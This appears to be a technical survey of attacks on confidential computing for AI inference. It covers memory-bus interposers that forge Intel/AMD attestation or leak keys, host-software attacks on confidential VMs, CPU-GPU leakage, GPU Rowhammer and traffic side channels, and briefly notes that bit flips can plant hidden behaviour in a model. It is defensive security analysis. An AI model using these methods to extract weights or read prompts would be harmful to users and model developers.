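Protecting the PCK better would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from an SGX program in Secret Network, a blockchain system, without attacking Intel's attestation. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential VM. Zen 5 has a feature that stops host software from reading a confidential VM's ciphertext, but a tap on the memory bus bypasses it.

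That last result shows that an attacker with physical access can extract a private key from a sealed VM. Whether a key could leave the VM was the central question in the dispute over attested TLS.

The method is less suited to reading whole prompts. An observer can recognize a value only if it comes from a small set or appears repeatedly at the same address, and ordinary text is more varied than entries in a fixed table. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that used encrypted memory traffic to extract model weights, but on a GPU server most of the weights stay in GPU memory and do not cross this bus during inference.

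### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Three related attacks quickly narrowed the security margin. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, compares the first two, both on the older DDR4 memory. One of these, WireTap, came from the same research groups as TEE.fail and also worked by observing repeated ciphertexts. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers needed less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that signs SGX quotes. They demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks and used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of them.

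Battering RAM is an active attack that uses an interposer to make two memory addresses map to the same physical location, so an attacker can use one address to reach data that the CPU protects under the other. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attack and the cheapest that works on DDR5. It uses an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The CPU cannot check whether the encrypted data it reads is current, so it accepts the old contents. The parts cost $159, excluding labor and development. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an alert user might notice, but this one runs at full speed. Installing it takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

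| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's PCK, and signing keys from programs in TEEs |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | A victim's VM in debug mode, or a forged launch measurement |

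DDRop attacks Intel's TDX in two ways. In the first, the attacker corrupts the settings of a victim's VM, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching the VM into debug mode. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%. Once the VM is in debug mode, the host can read its memory in plaintext and then restore the original settings. The VM's attestation never changes.

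In the second attack, the operator starts a VM with modified software and overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved VM. Intel's own code then issues a valid report that identifies the modified VM as the approved one. This is worse for inference than a borrowed GPU report, because the machine and the GPU are both genuine and properly connected. The operator could pass off a serving program that logs every prompt as one that logs nothing.

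De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with confidential VMs on AMD machines, but the forged attestation is specific to TDX.

### What "out of scope" means when the operator owns the building

Intel and AMD do not dispute these findings. Intel says its server memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. It says it published this limit in 2021, and did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to its list of affected processors but left its policy unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

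NVIDIA told the news site Ars Technica in October 2025 that physical controls, in addition to trust controls such as those of Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The point about physical controls is sound, but citing TDX is odd because TEE.fail had just defeated it.

The CPU vendors had, as they say, already published that their threat models exclude physical attacks. But as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and the cloud provider has physical access to the servers. NVIDIA's description of its threat model lists physical attacks as in scope. A customer would have to read the CPU vendors' technical papers to discover that the confidential VM, on which the GPU depends, is not protected from such attacks.

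How much physical attacks matter depends on whom the user wants to keep out. A large cloud company can guard its buildings well, and *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker who cannot reach the machine cannot install an interposer. TEEs therefore remain useful against remote intruders and administrators without physical access. But DDRop requires only one short visit, so guards must also watch technicians, contractors and hardware deliveries, and they cannot keep out police with a warrant.

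The building's security does not protect users from the cloud company itself, which can send in its own technician. The company does not have to tamper with the server that handles the prompts, because a PCK extracted from one machine in a workshop can sign quotes for any number of unprotected machines. Intel can revoke the PCK's certificate only after it learns of the extraction.

A model developer whose weights run on a customer's premises is in an even weaker position. Suppose the weights cost $100 million to train, and the developer's key broker releases the decryption key to any machine that presents a valid quote and GPU report. A customer with $1,000 of equipment and a suitable server could forge the quote, borrow the GPU report, receive the key and copy the weights. Repeating attestation every hour would not help, because the customer could forge each new quote.

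Networks that accept anonymous machine owners have the same problem with every owner. WireTap recommends that such networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. Targon is one of these networks, and it relies on TDX.

Several defences are available now, and each has a price:

- Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. It also prevents DDRop from switching another customer's VM into debug mode. It does not stop an operator from forging the measurement of the operator's own VM, and Intel does not offer it as a defence against passive taps such as TEE.fail.
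- A verifier can accept only CPUs on a list of machines in guarded buildings. Intel suggests that owners identify which platform certificates they hold, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. The user then has to trust whoever keeps the list and guards the buildings.
- Memory encryption that never repeats a ciphertext and detects old data would stop all four attacks at their source. Intel has said that a microcode update cannot provide this, so it requires new processors. The CPU would also have to store and check extra data for every block of memory, which is expensive at the scale of a terabyte.

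The list of approved CPUs is the most useful of these for an inference customer today. It excludes keys stolen from machines that aren't on the list, but it doesn't stop an insider with physical access to an approved machine. None of the four attacks targeted NVIDIA's Vera CPU, so none of this automatically applies to it.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

A malicious host can sometimes attack a confidential VM without physical access to the hardware. The host still schedules the VM, handles some of its interrupts and manages its memory, and researchers have repeatedly used these powers to attack the VM. Such attacks directly threaten GPU inference too, because the VM holds both the prompt and the session keys.

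Some attacks change what the VM does. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a host could break a VM's confidentiality and integrity on both SEV-SNP and TDX by sending it false interrupts at chosen moments. In the same year, *CacheWarp* described a way to discard some of an AMD VM's writes to memory, so that the VM continued with outdated values. The effect resembles DDRop's, but the attacker needs no equipment.

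*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on the table in which AMD's processors record who owns each page of memory. The table protects confidential VMs, but it is briefly exposed while the processor sets it up. A host that corrupts it then can switch VMs into debug mode and bypass attestation, with a 100% success rate.

*StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on AMD machines through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one processor core run two programs at once. The host, using one half of the core, could shift the stack pointer of a VM running on the other half. The stack pointer tells a program where to find its current working data. The researchers recovered a private key, bypassed a password check and gained full privileges inside the VM. The flaw also affected fully patched Zen 5 processors. The researchers recommend changing the microcode or the hardware.

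Until then, customers can turn SMT off, which halves the number of programs the CPU can run at once. This may not slow inference much, since encryption takes little CPU time, although preparing the next decode step also needs the CPU. A remote user can check this defence because AMD's attestation report shows whether SMT is on, and a VM's owner can set a policy that forbids SMT.

Other attacks only observe the VM, including some in the TDX studies that Gu and colleagues cite. TDXdown and TDXploit let the host run a VM one instruction at a time or count its instructions, and TELESCOPE reads performance counters on a neighboring core. The pattern of instructions can reveal a secret key when a program's steps depend on that key. According to *CacheWarp*, AMD has acknowledged that well-known cache attacks work on every version of SEV. Developers can defend a program by making it take the same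 steps whatever the secret is, but a large inference engine has far too much code to rewrite entirely this way.

Vendors can correct many of these flaws with new firmware or microcode, and a careful verifier will then refuse machines running older versions. That defence assumes the CPU's signing key is still secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on this key in AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which came out in 2021. The attack runs its own code on the CPU's security processor, then exploits a fault in the access controls of the chip's fuses to read the seed of the attestation key.

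AMD's attestation keys change with the firmware version, but an attacker who has read a Milan processor's seed can compute the keys for new versions too, so a firmware update does not restore trust in that server's reports. A cautious customer would refuse Milan processors or accept only specific chips on a list, each with an owner they trust. The demonstration does not cover the newer EPYC generation in the server that Gu and colleagues used to study the H100.

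### What leaks between the CPU and the GPU

Suppose the VM is sound and nobody has tapped the memory. The host can still watch the shared memory through which the VM and the GPU communicate. Before confidential computing, this traffic was very revealing, and researchers reconstructed entire neural networks by snooping on the connection between CPU and GPU. Encryption now hides the contents. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths on an H100 to find out what it leaves exposed:

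| Path | What stays protected | What the host can see or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The content of commands and replies | Sequence numbers, message lengths and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The content | Whether a transfer is small or large, from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | The content | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | The page-moving commands | SEC2's queue and its completion signals |
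| Wiping freed memory | The commands' integrity | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path leaks the most, because the driver leaves the command headers in plaintext. When a command fills more than one slot in the queue, the host can identify its type with high accuracy from the number of slots. The host can therefore follow what the driver is doing and interfere with the order of commands.

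To test the second path, the researchers timed all 4,394 transfers during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. If the host learns only whether each transfer was small or large, it gains at most 4,394 bits, or about 550 bytes, over the VM's life. These transfers carry the driver's own data, so even that much would reveal little about a prompt.

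The host can alter completion signals as well as read them. A false signal that SEC2 has finished wiping a piece of memory might cause the driver to reuse it before the old contents are gone. The memory would still be inside the GPU's protected region, so the host could not read it, but another program in the same VM might be able to. Gu and colleagues showed that the signal is exposed but did not demonstrate such a theft. They also found that SEC2's queue could in principle be redirected to false commands, although its signature checks may still block them.

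The researchers could inspect five of the six paths, and none of those five revealed a prompt, an output or a weight. They could not inspect the sixth, CUDA, which carries all three, because its code is closed. The tests used drivers from 2024 and early 2025, and NVIDIA has had the findings since then, so newer versions may leak less.

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and either making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. Making the times equal would mean small transfers take as long as large ones. This would hardly affect token generation if it applied only to the driver's management traffic. Applying it to CUDA's copies, which are already slow, would reduce performance much more.

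NVIDIA makes a similar trade-off inside the GPU, where confidential mode disables the performance counters and event timers. To profile a production server in the usual way, operators have to switch to the unprotected DevTools mode.

Disabling the timers does not close every timing channel. Code on the GPU can still read another clock, and the host can time the messages in shared memory with its own clock. *Invalidate+Compare* (2024), one of the cache attacks that Gu and colleagues cite, does not use a timer. Most attacks of this kind require the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim. A GPU in confidential mode normally belongs to a single VM, which protects users from one another's code better than disabling the timers does. That protection is lost if the VM's operator lets several customers run their own GPU programs in it.

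### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack on the integrity of memory. Memory cells lie in rows, and accessing one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) brought the attack to NVIDIA GPUs and notes that flipped bits can sharply reduce a model's accuracy or plant a hidden behavior in it. GPU memory in confidential mode would be a natural target, because the H100 does not encrypt it and nothing checks the weights again after loading.

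The usual protection against bit flips is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair small errors. *GPUHammer* produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 workstation card, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on, which worked at first. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, ECC also stopped GPUBreach, an attack from early 2026 that used flipped bits to gain full control of the computer.

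GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that University of Toronto researchers disclosed in August 2026, overcame error-correcting code (ECC) memory protection. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but with three it can "correct" the block to a wrong value. With so many flips, a few blocks contain more than one. In a one-day test with ECC on, the researchers caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed.

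Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and a confidential server would then have to repeat most of its startup. Undetected errors are rarer but worse, because the program continues with wrong data.

Whether this threatens confidential inference depends first on the type of memory:

| Memory | GPUs | Supports confidential mode | Flips in these attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
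| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | No | Yes, and on the A6000 even with ECC on |
| GDDR7 | RTX Pro 6000 | Yes | None reported |
| HBM | H100, H200, B200, B300 | Yes | None reported |

No published work has demonstrated Rowhammer on a data-center GPU in confidential mode, but that doesn't show these GPUs are immune. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich flipped bits in an older generation of HBM, using test boards instead of GPUs. Kaspersky reports that the GPUThor researchers think their technique could in theory work on newer accelerators. The RTX Pro 6000 should be tested first because its memory is a successor to a type already shown to be vulnerable.

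GPUThor also requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. In confidential mode the host cannot do that, because the GPU accepts work only over the VM's encrypted channels. Rowhammer is therefore available to a customer who can submit GPU code, but not to the operator, whom the TEE is mainly supposed to protect against. Users of a chat service that accepts only text have no obvious way to hammer memory, but customers who run their own code on shared GPUs do. In that kind of service the driver runs inside the confidential VM, so an attack like GPUBreach would give the attacker control of the VM itself. The Toronto researchers advise against sharing a GPU among customers, and recommend restricting untrusted GPU code and monitoring ECC error counts. Giving each customer a whole GPU wastes the capacity that small customers leave idle.

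### What an encrypted chat reveals

The easiest side channel to exploit requires no access to the server. Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length. If a reply begins with the tokens "The", " biopsy", " was" and " negative", and the service sends each one separately, an observer on the network sees packets of 3, 7, 4 and 9 bytes, plus a constant overhead for each packet.

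In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to guess the text from such sequences of lengths. The models accurately reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Services can prevent this by sending tokens in groups or padding each packet with random filler, and several did so after the disclosure.

The timing and overall size of encrypted traffic can still reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to distinguish conversations on one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from unrelated ones. They tested 28 language models, and for most the classifier was nearly perfect. For many of the models, it could flag conversations with no false alarms even when only one in 10,000 was on the topic, though it then missed most of those on the topic. That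 might be enough for an internet provider or a government that wanted a list of suspects. Each classifier is trained to detect one topic chosen in advance, so this is a much weaker ability than reading arbitrary chats.

A TEE does not affect any of this, because the encrypted packets have to leave through the operator's network. The operator is the best-placed observer because it sees the packets before they mix with other traffic and can also watch the bounce buffer, where each decode step leaves a small encrypted message. Large batches make the bounce-buffer messages less revealing, since one step serves many users. A customer who rents a whole machine for privacy and sends one request at a time loses this protection.

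The defences use more bandwidth or delay the text. If a reply has 500 tokens of about 4 bytes each, padding every token to 32 bytes raises the text from 2,000 to 16,000 bytes, which is still little data for a chat. If the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds, sending ten at a time makes the text arrive in bursts every 200 milliseconds. Padding alone does not hide the number of tokens or their timing, and McDonald and Bar Or found that padding, grouping tokens and injecting false packets each weakened their attack without stopping it. A service could hide almost everything by waiting until the reply is complete and padding it to one of a few standard lengths. In the earlier example of a 500-token reply, the user would then wait about 10.5 seconds for any text to appear, instead of half a second.

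Speculative decoding adds another signal, because the model confirms more tokens per step when the text is easy to predict. Turning it off removes the signal but also the speedup.

Response times can also reveal information about a customer's prompts to other customers. Many services save the KV cache of a prompt's opening and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way, which shortens the time to first token. If customers share these caches, one can send a guess and tell from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text. Stanford researchers detected caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). Attestation would not reveal such sharing as a fault. Giving each customer a separate cache closes the channel, but the service must then process common openings again for every customer.
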